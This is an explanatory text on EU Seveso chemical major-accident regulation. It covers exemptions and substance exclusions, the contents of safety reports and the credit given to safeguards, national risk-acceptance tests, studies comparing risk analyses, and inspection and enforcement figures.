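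- **Classification:** the substance belongs to a general hazard category in the annex but cannot create a major-accident hazard, so the category is inappropriate for this purpose.

The containment criterion came closest to giving credit for a safeguard, but it was strict. A large chlorine tank with three alarms and a scrubber would not meet it, because all of them could fail at once. Small sealed containers might meet it if no event, even a fire through the whole warehouse, could release enough of their contents to cause a major accident. None of the criteria gave credit for alarms, automatic valves, training or maintenance.

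A dispensation also did not change a site's tier. In the recitals to the Decision, the European Commission stated that the criteria did not affect the qualifying quantities for the safety report. Substances that met the location criterion therefore still counted towards the site's total, unlike those that an operator leaves out under the 2% rule. An upper-tier site with a dispensation still had to submit a safety report and run a safety management system. Under a separate provision, the authority could waive the external emergency plan.

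How often authorities used Article 9(6) is unclear. Each authority had to send the Commission a list of the sites concerned, with reasons, and the Commission passed the lists on every year to a committee under the directive. The article did not require anyone to publish them. According to IEEP, there were 4,528 upper-tier establishments in December 2008 and 98% of the operators had submitted a safety report, but that figure would include narrowed reports. The 1996 directive ceased to apply on 31 May 2015, and the present Directive has no equivalent of Article 9(6).

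### The 2010 proposal to exempt individual sites

The Commission returned to the subject because the EU was changing how it classified chemicals. The old system had the categories "toxic" and "very toxic". The new system, CLP, divides acute toxicity by how toxic a substance is and by whether a person swallows it, absorbs it through the skin or breathes it in, so the old categories had no one-to-one equivalents. Later reclassifications would also keep changing the Directive's scope.

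The proposed Article 4 would have let the Commission exempt some substances from the Directive and bring others under it. If a substance could not create a major-accident hazard, because of its form, properties, concentration or generic packaging, for example, the Commission could list it in a new Part 3 of Annex I, and the Directive would no longer apply to it anywhere. The Commission could do this by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given by Parliament and the Council. If an unlisted substance did present a major-accident hazard, a member state could take its own measures, and the Commission could add the substance to the annex, also by delegated act.

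Paragraph 3 contained the exemption for individual sites. It applied where specific conditions at an establishment, such as packaging and containment or location and quantities, meant that particular substances there could not create a major-accident hazard. The member state could then decide not to apply Articles 7 to 19 to that establishment. It would send the Commission a list of exempted sites, with their inventories and its reasons, and the Commission would forward the lists once a year to a forum of national authorities, for information only.

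Articles 7 to 19 contained almost everything in the Directive that affects a site day to day. An exempted operator would have needed no prevention policy, safety report or emergency plan, and the Directive's rules on land-use planning, public information and inspections would no longer have covered the site. The operator would still have had the general duty to take all necessary measures, and would still have had to submit a notification and report significant changes in its stock or processes. But the authority would have lost the routine inspections that could reveal unreported changes.

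The Commission intended to base the criteria on the 1998 Decision, so a test that had only allowed sites to shorten a document would have removed most of their duties. The draft also required proof about "particular substances" but exempted the whole establishment. The Commission presumably had in mind sites that came under the Directive only because of those substances, but the article did not limit the exemption to such sites.

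The proposal also conflicted with the Commission's own argument that EU action was needed to avoid significantly different levels of protection, because each country would have decided which sites to exempt. Shared criteria would have reduced the differences, but authorities could still have applied them more or less strictly.

### Parliament's amendments and the Council's doubts

In October 2011 the European Parliament's environment committee, with the Hungarian member János Áder as rapporteur, tabled its report, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*. The committee accepted exemptions in principle and wanted assessments to begin quickly after a reclassification, to spare operators and authorities unnecessary work. But it reduced what an individual site could gain from an exemption.

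Under the committee's version, an exempted upper-tier site would not have needed the safety report, emergency plans or public information required only of upper-tier sites. The committee wanted the lower-tier duties to apply in all cases so that the level of protection would not fall. An exempted site would therefore have had roughly the same duties as a lower-tier one, the closest any of these texts came to letting conditions at a site lower its tier. Even then, the operator would have had to show that its substances could not create a major-accident hazard, not merely that it controlled the risk well.

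The committee also removed the words "such as", which turned the Commission's examples of site conditions into a complete list: packaging and containment, or location and quantities. Under that wording, an operator could not have argued that some other condition, like a well-trained emergency team, should count.

The Commission had left the exemption criteria in Annex VII blank and planned to add them by delegated act by 30 June 2013. The committee objected that the criteria determined the scope of the exemptions and were therefore an essential part of the law. It inserted the four criteria from 1998 and invited the Commission to propose better ones while the directive was still under negotiation. The committee was more willing to delegate changes that made the rules stricter, and would have let the Commission lower a substance's threshold by delegated act after a member state had raised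 the issue.

Governments also had doubts. Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, a file on the law's passage through the EU institutions, includes a progress report that the Council discussed in the first half of 2011. Ministers broadly agreed on operators' obligations, emergency plans and domino effects (accidents that spread from one site to another), but derogations, "in particular for individual establishments", were among the points still open.

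In 2012 Parliament adopted the final compromise with the Council by 593 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. The compromise deleted the exemption for individual sites, the new Part 3 and every other reference to derogations. Parltrack lists the deletion without a reason. The most likely explanation is that the governments disagreed and Parliament objected both to weaker protection and to leaving the criteria to the Commission. Deleting the site-level exemption resolved the objection about protection, and requiring the ordinary legislative procedure for every exclusion resolved the one about the Commission.

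| Text | Condition for relief | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso II, Article 9(6), until 2015 | Substances at the site are in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard | National authorities | Narrower safety report, same tier |
| Commission proposal, 2010 | Substances at the site cannot create a major-accident hazard because of conditions there | Member state | Only the general duty and notification remain |
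| Parliament committee, 2011 | The same, with the criteria written into the directive | Competent authority | Roughly lower-tier duties remain |
| Present Directive, Article 4 | It is impossible in practice for the substance to cause a major accident | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Substance excluded at every site |

### "Impossible in practice"

Article 4 of the present Directive requires the Commission to assess whether it is "impossible in practice" for a substance to release matter or energy that could create a major accident, under both normal and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. The Commission must do this when a member state notifies it of a substance, and otherwise where appropriate.

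The Commission must base its assessment on at least one of three characteristics. The first is the substance's physical form, both in normal handling and after it has escaped from its container. The second is its inherent properties, especially those that govern how it spreads, such as molecular mass and saturated vapour pressure (a measure of how readily a liquid evaporates). The third, for mixtures, is the maximum concentration of the dangerous component.

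A toxic liquid that barely evaporates at room temperature would pool after a spill and poison few people by inhalation. That would not be enough to exclude it, because the supporting information must also cover the temperatures and pressures it might meet in a foreseeable accident such as a fire. If the liquid also harms aquatic life, the Commission would have to consider a spill into a river, where low vapour pressure makes no difference.

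When deciding whether to exclude a substance, the Commission also considers containment and generic packing where appropriate, particularly where specific EU legislation covers them. "Generic" means the way industry normally packs the substance. A sealed container that is standard for a substance throughout the EU can support an exclusion, but one operator's double-walled tank cannot. Because the exclusion would apply at every site, including the worst-run, the Commission can rely only on protection that every site would have.

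An individual operator cannot start the Article 4 exclusion process itself. It would have to persuade its government to notify the Commission, or persuade the Commission to act without a notification. If the Commission then finds an exclusion appropriate, it has to present a legislative proposal, which Parliament and the Council have to adopt. The present Directive took about a year and a half from proposal to adoption. An exclusion would not necessarily end an operator's duties, because member states may keep or introduce stricter rules.

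The EU does not appear to have excluded any substance by this route since 2012. It is harder to tell whether the Commission has assessed substances and then decided against a proposal, because such a decision would not change Annex I. The Commission's four-yearly reports on the Directive are supposed to take the implementation of Article 4 into account, so they are the natural place to look for rejected cases.

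Legislators corrected some side effects of the new classification more simply, by naming substances in the annex. When the European Commission drafted the present Directive, it gave anhydrous ammonia, boron trifluoride and hydrogen sulphide their own entries to keep their thresholds unchanged. It also moved heavy fuel oil into the entry for petroleum products, which has high thresholds. These changes kept many sites out of a stricter tier or outside the Directive altogether, regardless of the condition of their tanks.

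## What must a safety report prove, and how do safeguards earn credit in it?

An upper-tier operator has to show in its safety report that it knows which major accidents could happen on its site and has taken the necessary measures against them. Alarms, valves and training do not affect the site's tier, but they count in the report because each can make an accident less likely or less harmful. The operator must support any credit it claims for these safeguards with evidence. Countries differ on how much evidence is enough, and expert teams have reached very different results for the same plant.

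### The five purposes of the report

In Article 10 of the Directive, the European Parliament and Council give the report five purposes. The operator must:

1. demonstrate that it has put a major-accident prevention policy into effect, with a safety management system to carry it out;
2. demonstrate that it has identified the hazards and the possible accident scenarios, and has taken the necessary measures to prevent such accidents and limit their consequences;
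3. demonstrate that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of all equipment linked to major-accident hazards are adequately safe and reliable;
4. demonstrate that it has an internal emergency plan, and supply the information that public authorities need for the external one;
5. give the authority enough information to decide on new activities or developments around existing sites.

To meet the second requirement, the operator has to connect each measure to an accident it is meant to prevent or limit, so a list of equipment is not enough. The third requirement covers the whole life of the equipment, so a well-designed valve also has to be maintained.

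The operator of a new site must send the safety report a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. Operators of sites already in the upper tier when the Directive took effect had until 1 June 2016, and those whose earlier report was still valid had to send only the parts that had changed. The report must name the organisations that helped to write it.

The operator must review the report at least every five years and after any major accident on its site. It must also review the report when new facts or technical knowledge justify it, on its own initiative or at the authority's request. Such knowledge can come from accidents and, as far as possible, from near misses. A tank failure in one country can therefore justify a review of the report on a similar tank in another.

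The authority must examine the report and tell the operator its conclusions "within a reasonable period of receipt". The Directive sets no number of days, but the operator of a new site must receive the conclusions before construction or operation starts. Even if the conclusions are favourable, the operator still bears the burden of proof under Article 5.

### What goes into the report

Annex II lists the minimum contents of a safety report. The operator of the site with 20 tonnes of chlorine and 40 tonnes of ammonia must first describe the site's surroundings, including the weather, the geology, nearby water and, if necessary, its history. Wind and air stability determine where a gas cloud would drift, and an old mine shaft could undermine a tank. The operator must also identify neighbouring sites and developments that could cause an accident or make one worse, even if the Directive does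 not cover them.

The operator next identifies the parts of the site that could cause a major accident and explains how staff run them. The inventory lists each substance's name, the maximum quantity likely to be present, its toxicity, and its behaviour in normal use and in foreseeable accidents.

The core of the report is the risk analysis. The operator must describe the events that could trigger each accident scenario, whether operational (a pump failure), external (a fire at a neighbouring plant) or natural (a flood). It must also give the scenarios' "probability or the conditions under which they occur". This wording allows both of the main European approaches, calculating how often an accident would happen or explaining what would have to go wrong.

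The operator also has to assess the extent and severity of the harm, with maps or equivalent descriptions of the areas likely to be affected. It must review past accidents with the same substances and processes, and state which measures it has taken to prevent similar ones.

Last, the operator describes the equipment that limits harm once something has escaped. The examples in Annex II include gas detectors, water sprays, shut-off valves, catch pots for spilled liquid and basins that hold back contaminated firefighting water. The operator also describes how the site raises the alarm and which people and equipment it can call on.

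### The management system and the prevention policy

Safeguards work only if people maintain them, so Annex III lists seven subjects that the safety management system must address. The first is organisation and personnel, including the training of employees and of subcontractors whose work matters for safety. The others are the identification of hazards, operational control, management of change, emergency planning, performance monitoring, and audit and review.

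Operational control includes maintenance, alarm management and the control of ageing and corroded equipment. Managing change requires a procedure for planning modifications, so that an engineer who replaces a pump also checks whether the old shut-off valve can still close against the new pump's pressure. Monitoring includes a system for reporting near misses, particularly those in which a protective measure failed. If an alarm stays silent and a worker happens to notice the rising level in time, the failure still shows that the alarm is less reliable than assumed in the safety report.

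Lower-tier operators write a major-accident prevention policy but no safety report. The policy must state the company's aims and management responsibilities and commit it to keep improving its control of the hazards. It must be proportionate to those hazards, and the operator sends it to the authority only where national law requires that. A lower-tier operator without a full safety management system must still take account of the principles in Annex III.

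A lower-tier operator has no safety report, so it must prove in some other way that its measures are sufficient. In Britain, where the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations implemented the Directive, the COMAH Competent Authority normally asks for that proof during a site inspection, according to *All Measures Necessary* (2016), its guide for inspectors on environmental accidents.

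### How a safeguard changes the result

Suppose road tankers fill the site's ammonia tank. The ordinary level control fails once in 100 years on average, and a delivery then continues into a full tank. Two safeguards can still prevent a large release. A high-level alarm warns the staff, who stop the pump, but this fails 1 time in 10 because the alarm may not sound or nobody may react in time. An automatic trip that closes the inlet valve fails 1 time in 100.

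If the failures are independent, the frequency of the release is

1/100 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per year.

The alarm divides the frequency of the release by 10 and the trip divides it by 100, so together they make the release a thousand times less likely than with no safeguard.

That result assumes that the alarm and the trip fail independently. Suppose instead that both read the same level sensor, which fails 1 time in 200 when needed. Overall, the alarm still fails 1 time in 10 and the trip 1 time in 100, so each looks as good as before when tested separately. But a sensor failure now disables both. The chance that both fail is 0.005 from the sensor, plus about 0.0005 from cases where the sensor works but they fail for separate reasons. The frequency becomes 0.01 × 0.0055 = 0.000055 per year, or about 1 in 18,000, more than five times the earlier figure.

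If the ordinary level control also relies on that sensor, a single sensor fault could both start the overfilling and disable the alarm and the trip, so neither safeguard would protect against it.

| Arrangement | Frequency of a large release, per year |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 in 100 |
| Alarm only | 1 in 1,000 |
| Trip only | 1 in 10,000 |
| Alarm and trip with separate sensors | 1 in 100,000 |
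| Alarm and trip sharing a sensor | About 1 in 18,000 |
| Alarm, trip and ordinary control sharing a sensor whose fault starts the overfilling | 1 in 100 |

The COMAH Competent Authority uses nearly the same case as an example of a common mistake. If an alarm and a trip on a tank share a level sensor, the operator can take credit for only one protective layer. The guide also warns against counting the same person as two layers, because an employee who has ignored an alarm might also fail to close a manual valve.

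A failure rate also depends on testing. Suppose the trip develops a fault once in 50 years on average, and only a test or a real emergency would reveal it. With a test every year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the trip is faulty when needed is about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the 1 in 100 used above. If the company lets the interval slip to five years, the chance rises to about 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05, and the release becomes five times as likely, at 1 in 20,000 a year. The plant drawings would look the same in both cases, so the report has to cover the management system as well as the hardware, and the authority has to check the plant itself.

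Some safeguards act only after a release has begun. Suppose gas detectors close the remaining valves within a minute in 9 cases out of 10. The release that happens once in 100,000 years then splits into a short release, with a frequency of 9 in a million per year, and a long one, with a frequency of 1 in a million per year. The long release is still possible, so it belongs in the report. Operators often claim that a containment wall or an emergency team removes the potential for a major accident. The British guide classes this as an error because such measures only make the worst outcome less likely. A smaller tank would reduce how much ammonia could escape even if every safeguard failed.

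### When is the proof good enough?

The Directive does not say whether 1 in 100,000 a year is acceptable, and each country has filled that gap in its own way.

Since Brexit, COMAH has been purely British law, but it keeps the duty to take all measures necessary. The COMAH Competent Authority considers the duty met when the operator has shown that the risk is "broadly acceptable" or "as low as reasonably practicable", and inspectors have accepted and verified this. Any higher risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost.

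In the middle band, an operator starts by adopting good practice, such as recognised engineering standards and industry codes. It then has to answer two questions for each scenario, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" It can leave out a measure because of cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

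For cases in between, the 2016 guide values preventing one death at about £1.8 million in 2013 prices and multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor between 1 and 10, which rises with the risk. Suppose the ammonia release would kill ten people and the tank will run for another 20 years. Giving the trip its own sensor lowers the frequency from 0.000055 to 0.00001 a year, which prevents 0.009 deaths on average (0.000045 × 10 × 20) and is worth about £16,000. If the sensor costs £50,000, the operator would not have to buy it at a factor of 1, but at a factor of 10 it would have to spend up to about £160,000.

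The calculation is harder to manipulate than it looks, because the guide applies it only to measures beyond good practice. The guide describes separate sensors as typical in safety-critical systems, so an operator could hardly use the £16,000 to argue for a shared sensor on a new tank. On an existing tank, the operator would need a detailed justification for sharing one.

British inspectors also look at the whole site. For one class of serious environmental accident, the guide treats a total frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable, for each river or other receptor at risk. On a site with 20 such scenarios, each scenario's share is one-twentieth of those figures, so any scenario at or above 1 in 200,000 a year needs a closer look. The ammonia release, at 1 in 100,000, would need one if it could also do that much damage to a river. The site might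 still pass, because its other scenarios could be far below their share.

France uses probability more systematically. A ministerial order of 29 September 2005 governs the hazard study, the French counterpart of the safety report, and sorts accidents into five probability classes. Class A covers accidents with a yearly probability above 1 in 100, class E covers those below 1 in 100,000, and each class in between spans a factor of ten. Authorities consider the class together with the number of people the accident would expose.

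The order also limits which safeguards an operator may count. They must be effective and act fast enough for the event they are meant to control, and the operator must test and maintain them so that they stay that way. An operator therefore cannot count a water curtain that takes ten minutes to start against a gas cloud that crosses the site boundary in two. With separate sensors, the ammonia release is on the border between classes D and E, but with the shared sensor it is clearly in class D.

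Germany relies mainly on a technical standard. Its Major Accidents Ordinance, the *Störfall-Verordnung*, requires plants to be built and run according to the state of safety technology, meaning advanced processes, equipment and operating methods whose suitability in practice appears assured. An operator has to show that its overfill protection meets this standard, but does not need to calculate that overfilling happens once in 100,000 years.

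| Country | Main test | The shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Risk as low as reasonably practicable, with good practice as the minimum | Credit for only one of the two safeguards |
| France | Probability class, considered with the number of people exposed | Moves the release from the D/E border into class D |
| Germany | State of safety technology | A question of whether the design meets the current standard |

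Each test has a weakness. The British test leaves much to negotiation about costs, and HSE says there is no simple formula for it. A French operator whose estimate is close to a class boundary gains by assuming a slightly lower failure rate. The German test avoids both problems but is less useful for comparing the remaining risks of two plants that both meet the standard. In practice the systems overlap, since British operators also start from engineering standards and all three countries require an analysis of what could go wrong.

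HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* lists nine sets of criteria for assessing a report, including mechanical engineering, control systems, human factors and emergency response. Older guides cover particular kinds of site, such as chlorine plants and whisky warehouses. Under HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)*, an operator should show a clear link between its measures and the hazards it has described, and explain how those measures prevent foreseeable failures. In Ireland, under the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), the inspector can accept the report, ask for more information, or reject the report as seriously deficient and require a new one.

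Operators do not always supply enough information on the extent and severity of their possible accidents, a basic item in Annex II. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a policy note for assessors, records that the regulator had asked many operators for more, but gives no failure rate.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

When a safety report depends on estimated frequencies, another analyst might reach different ones. The ASSURANCE project, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory coordinated, tested this between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. Seven teams analysed the same real ammonia store. They included some of the most experienced analysts in Europe, from HSE's major-hazards unit, the French institute INERIS, the Dutch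 institute TNO and the University of Bologna.

The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a loading station for road tankers. The teams visited the store together once, received the same documents and could ask the staff questions. Each team first identified possible accidents in its own way, then calculated the risks. Finally, the teams worked through a common set of scenarios to find out why their results differed.

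| Accident | Lowest and highest estimate of frequency | Ratio | Distance within which the cloud could kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 125 a year | 615 | 118 to 2,300 m |
| Road tanker's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 480 a year | 14,000 | 200 to 680 m |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 77,000 a year | 33 | 570 to 3,800 m |
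| Ship's tank ruptures | 1 in 4.3 million to 1 in 17,500 a year | 248 | 65 to 10,000 m |

The distances are for a light wind and stable air, in which a cloud disperses slowly. For the road tanker's arm, a more detailed table in the same report has a higher top estimate, 1 in 270 a year, which would raise the ratio to about 25,000. In the French system, the lowest estimate would put this accident in class E and the highest in class B.

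Some of the reasons were mundane. For one 10-inch pipe, teams used lengths ranging from 10 to 900 metres in their calculations. Some teams treated a pipe as in use all year when it carried ammonia only part of the time, and some left out valves and flanges. Others took different failure rates from the same database. For the ship's tank, the main difficulty was scientific, because experts disagreed on how much of the ammonia spilled onto water dissolves and how much evaporates.

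The differences affected the final results. With an artificially dense population around the store, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected by an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most cautious team. The contours that planners would draw around the plant also varied.

The teams agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six that calculated frequencies placed the complete rupture of a road tanker among the least likely events, and four of the six ranked failure of the ship's loading arm as the most likely. This suggests that such an analysis is more useful for deciding where a site should next spend money on safety than for judging whether it meets a fixed limit.

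The seventh team counted barriers, meaning how many independent things would have to go wrong before an accident, instead of calculating frequencies. It found four for the ship's loading arm, so it ranked that accident among the least likely on its list, and only one or two for the rupture of the road tanker. That is almost the reverse of the other teams' ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues attributed the difference to counting barriers without judging how strong they were. If four independent safeguards each fail half the time, all four fail together 1 time in 16, so they stop fewer accidents than one safeguard that fails 1 time in 100.

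The experiment probably overstates the spread between real safety reports in some respects, because an operator knows how long its own pipes are and national rules often prescribe the data and models to use. But it may also understate the spread, because the project left out a detailed analysis of human and management factors, on which judgements may differ even more, and the teams had agreed on some common assumptions in advance. In an earlier exercise on system reliability, the margins of error that individual teams gave were much narrower than the gaps between the teams. A margin stated in one safety report is therefore weak evidence that another competent analyst's result would fall within it.

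### ARAMIS and the rating of safeguards

ARAMIS, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2002 to 2004, developed a common method for safety reports under Seveso II to make such analyses more consistent. The method uses a diagram called a bow tie. The release is the knot in the middle, with possible causes branching to the left and possible consequences to the right. The analyst places each safeguard on the branch it interrupts, so the diagram shows what each safeguard protects against and which branches have no protection.

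ARAMIS rated a safeguard by its effectiveness, its response time and its "level of confidence". Each level corresponds to a factor of ten in reliability. A safeguard at level 1 fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100, and one at level 2 fails between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 1,000. In the ammonia example, the alarm would be at level 1 and the trip at level 2. Using the cautious end of each range, they would together divide the frequency by 1,000.

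The method then adjusted for management. Assessors audited the safety management system and surveyed staff attitudes to safety, and poor results lowered the level of confidence that a safeguard had earned by design. If poor maintenance took the trip from level 2 to level 1, the calculated frequency of the ammonia release would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. The contents of Annex III therefore directly affect the calculated frequency, whereas a conventional report might describe the management system in one chapter and calculate frequencies in another without connecting them.

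The correction remains a judgement, because no measurement shows exactly how many failures a weak training programme causes. Teams that rate safeguards on the same scale can also still disagree about how often the initiating failure occurs, and in ASSURANCE the teams differed most on the frequencies of basic failures. The approach is most useful for making assumptions visible, so that an inspector who sees a trip rated level 2 can ask for the test records that justify it.

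### What the public can see

Article 22 of the Directive limits the public's right to see an upper-tier site's safety report and inventory. The authority can withhold parts of either document, whether or not the operator asks, on the grounds in the EU's law on access to environmental information. These include public security and commercial confidentiality.

When the authority withholds parts of a safety report, the amended version must contain at least general information on the major-accident hazards and their potential effects on health and the environment. If the authority refuses a request for information, the person who made it can seek a review, as with other environmental information.

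People can also get some information without asking for the report. For every site, the public must have permanent access to the operator's name, a simple explanation of the activity, the main dangerous substances, how the site would warn people, and the date of the last site visit or where to find it online. For upper-tier sites, Annex V also requires a summary of the main types of accident scenario and the measures to control them.

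A family living near the ammonia tank would therefore learn that a toxic release is possible and that the company has safeguards against overfilling. It might not learn that the company puts the frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, or that the alarm and the trip share a sensor. One reason to withhold such details is that a map of the worst releases, with a list of the valves that prevent them, would also help someone who wanted to cause one. But the less the public version contains, the more readers must rely on the authority to have checked the calculation.

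## How do inspectors check that the safeguards exist and work?

Inspectors visit a site, compare the plant with the operator's documents, and report what the operator must put right. If the safeguards are seriously deficient, the authority must stop the site from operating. Article 20 of the Directive requires inspections in both tiers. It is also one of the few provisions under which good safeguards and a good record can lighten an operator's burden without changing the site's tier.

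### What an inspection covers

The European Union's definition of an inspection includes site visits, checks of the operator's internal systems and documents, and any follow-up. Inspections must not depend on the authority having received a safety report, so an operator cannot delay a visit by sending the report late. Authorities also inspect lower-tier sites, which do not have to write safety reports.

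Under Article 20, inspectors must examine a site's technical, organisational and managerial systems in a planned way. The operator must prove to them that its safeguards are sufficient, as Article 5 also requires. Inspectors also check that the safety report, or any other report, matches the conditions on site and that the public has received the information it is due.

At the ammonia tank from the previous section, the inspector might check the technical part by following the cables to see whether the alarm and the automatic trip share a level sensor. For the organisational part, the inspector could ask who answers the alarm at night and what other work that person has. For the managerial part, the inspector might ask who may postpone the yearly test of the trip and whether anyone senior finds out. The inspector would learn of a missed test only from the test records and the people who keep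 them.

Each authority must have an inspection plan that lists all its sites. The plan must include groups of sites where an accident at one could cause an accident at another, and sites where outside hazards could make an accident more likely or more harmful. The authority uses the plan to draw up a programme of routine visits. It must also investigate serious complaints, accidents, near misses and breaches as soon as possible, even if no routine visit is due.

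The authority has four months after an inspection to send the operator its conclusions and the actions needed. It must make sure the operator takes them within a reasonable period. If the inspectors find an important case of non-compliance, they must inspect again within six months. The Directive does not define "important" or "reasonable" here.

### Spot checks

No inspector can test everything on a large chemical site in a day or two. The French state publishes inspection reports on Géorisques, its website on natural and industrial risks. In one report, on the Rouen plant of Lubrizol, a maker of lubricant additives, the inspectors focused on emergency plans and toxic risk. They wrote that the check was not exhaustive and that compliance remained the operator's responsibility. At Lubrizol's other upper-tier plant in Normandy, at Oudalle, inspectors spot-checked the equipment that protects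 against toxic releases, including the emergency neutralisation units, according to Géorisques.

If a site has 200 safeguards and 10 are faulty, an inspector who spot-checks 10 at random has about a 59% chance of missing every faulty one. Checking 30 cuts that chance to about 19%. Inspectors do better than random choice because they pick the safeguards that matter most and those most likely to have been neglected. One fault can also point to a wider problem. If a test on one valve is overdue, the company may be scheduling its other tests badly too, which is a reason for Article 20 to cover management as well as hardware.

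Inspectors with limited time can also check many sites for the same weakness. French inspectors did this in a 2025 campaign on ageing equipment, according to *Retour d'expérience des inspections 2025* by DREAL Normandie, one of the environment ministry's regional offices (DREALs). A state modernisation plan launched in 2010 requires operators to check equipment regularly to prevent leaks, and the campaign mainly checked whether operators understood the rules and kept applying them. The minister's priorities for 2026 include a campaign on maintenance strategies. Inspectors in the south of the country plan to use it to check the upkeep of storage tanks in particular, according to DREAL Occitanie's *Plan de modernisation des installations industrielles*.

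Inspectors from different countries also compare methods. A June 2024 meeting agenda from the Joint Research Centre (2024), the Commission's scientific service, included work on common inspection criteria for warehouses and a presentation of a Belgian tool for inspecting them. Such criteria are not binding, but they give inspectors who rarely see a chemical warehouse a list of what colleagues elsewhere have learned to look for.

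### Fewer visits for a good record

By default, inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. The authority may set different intervals if it bases its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the sites' major-accident hazards. The appraisal must consider at least each site's potential impact on human health and the environment, and its record of compliance with the Directive.

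Under the default rule, the two chlorine depots compared earlier, one well protected and the other not, would each get two visits over two years. After a systematic appraisal, the authority could use the same total effort to visit the well-protected depot once and the other three times in that period. Both would still have all the upper-tier duties.

Safeguards count indirectly. Neither of the two criteria mentions valves or alarms, and a site's potential impact depends largely on its stock and surroundings, which may be identical for both depots. The difference then has to come from the compliance record, meaning what inspectors found when they looked at the equipment on earlier visits. The two criteria are only a minimum, though, so an authority can add its own, such as the quality of the safety management system.

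This kind of credit avoids the main objection to lowering the tier. The operator still writes the documents the authority needs to judge the safeguards, and if the next visit goes badly, the authority can return to yearly visits without changing the site's legal status. But inspectors who seldom visit a site will find few faults there, and the clean compliance record then becomes a reason to keep visits infrequent. The Directive sets no maximum interval between inspections for sites under a systematic appraisal. The Commission considers that the criteria must make the programme at least as effective as fixed intervals, but the Directive provides no way to measure this.

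Countries have used the option very differently. In European Commission data for 2015 to 2018, published in 2021, twelve states visited all their upper-tier sites yearly, among them France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland. Ten used systematic appraisal for all of theirs, including Italy, Belgium, Finland and the United Kingdom, which was then still a member. Germany, which has the most sites, used it for about three quarters of its upper-tier sites.

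### When the authority stops a site

Under Article 19, a member state must prohibit the use of a site, or the part concerned, if the measures to prevent and limit major accidents are "seriously deficient". A serious failure to carry out the actions required by an inspection report counts as evidence of such deficiency. The state may also prohibit use if the operator has not sent the notification, a report or other required information on time. The operator can appeal against a prohibition.

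In its latest four-yearly report, the Commission recorded 67 prohibited sites in nine member states from 2019 to 2022, or 0.6% of the 11,059 sites it counted. In the previous four years there were 30 prohibited sites in eleven states, and a third of those sites were in Germany. It is hard to know whether the increase comes from worse sites, stricter authorities or better records. Countries certainly record milder sanctions differently. The Netherlands and Romania reported 93% of the 8,207 coercive measures of all kinds from 2015 to 2018, but they cannot have had almost all the poor operators.

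Slovakia reported only €25,250 in total fines for those four years, and Latvia €6,335. The Commission explained that authorities usually prefer warnings and corrective action, and that cooperation with operators generally works well. That is plausible, since a company that fixes a valve after a letter has done what the law requires, but the approach fails if nobody goes back to check.

One example is the explosion of a liquefied petroleum gas station at Crevedia, north-west of Bucharest, in August 2023, though the Directive may not have covered the site. According to Antonescu (2023), in *Crevedia Explosion/Company that owned the LPG station, fined in 2020*, the national emergency inspectorate found in its files that the owner had received three fines in 2020, totalling 50,000 lei (about €10,000). The company had not kept to the safety measures on which its 2011 fire authorisation was based,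 and it was using an unapproved pump. Its shareholders then decided to close the station, which on paper solved the problem three years before the explosion.

The Directive covers such a station only if it holds at least 50 tonnes of gas, so Article 20 may not have applied. If it had, the authority would have had to ensure that the operator carried out the corrective actions, and an important breach would have required a second inspection within six months. An inspector could have seen from the gate whether the station was closed.

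### How often do inspectors come?

The European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) has the latest EU-wide figures. A study by the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler (2017) covers the period before 2015.

| Period | Upper-tier sites inspected at least yearly | Lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years | Sites prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
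| 2012–2014 | 58% | not in the study's summary | not in the study's summary |
| 2015–2018 | 69% | 65% or 92% | 30 |
| 2019–2022 | 65% | 86% | 67 |

According to the Commission, authorities inspected the other 35% of upper-tier sites in 2019–2022 under a systematic appraisal, which allows longer intervals between visits, so these sites had not necessarily missed a legally required visit. When the consultancy left countries that used systematic appraisal out of its 2012–2014 figures, the share inspected rose from 58% to 79%. The remaining countries had a duty to visit yearly, so about a fifth of their upper-tier sites had missed a visit that the law required.

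For lower-tier sites, the 2025 report describes an improvement from 65% to 86%. But the Commission's 2021 report put the earlier figure at 92% (6,140 of 6,686 sites). If the 2021 figure is right, inspections became less frequent. The 2025 report does not explain the difference.

Overlapping data may explain part of it. The questionnaire in the *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014) asked states how many upper-tier sites were under systematic appraisal and, separately, how many received yearly visits. Some sites belong in both answers, and some states counted them twice. The national shares in the 2021 report's charts give much lower totals than its text, about 47% for upper-tier sites and 52% for lower-tier ones, probably because the charts put each site under one heading only. Because the method of counting can move the figure by twenty percentage points, a change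 of four points between two periods is too small to mean much.

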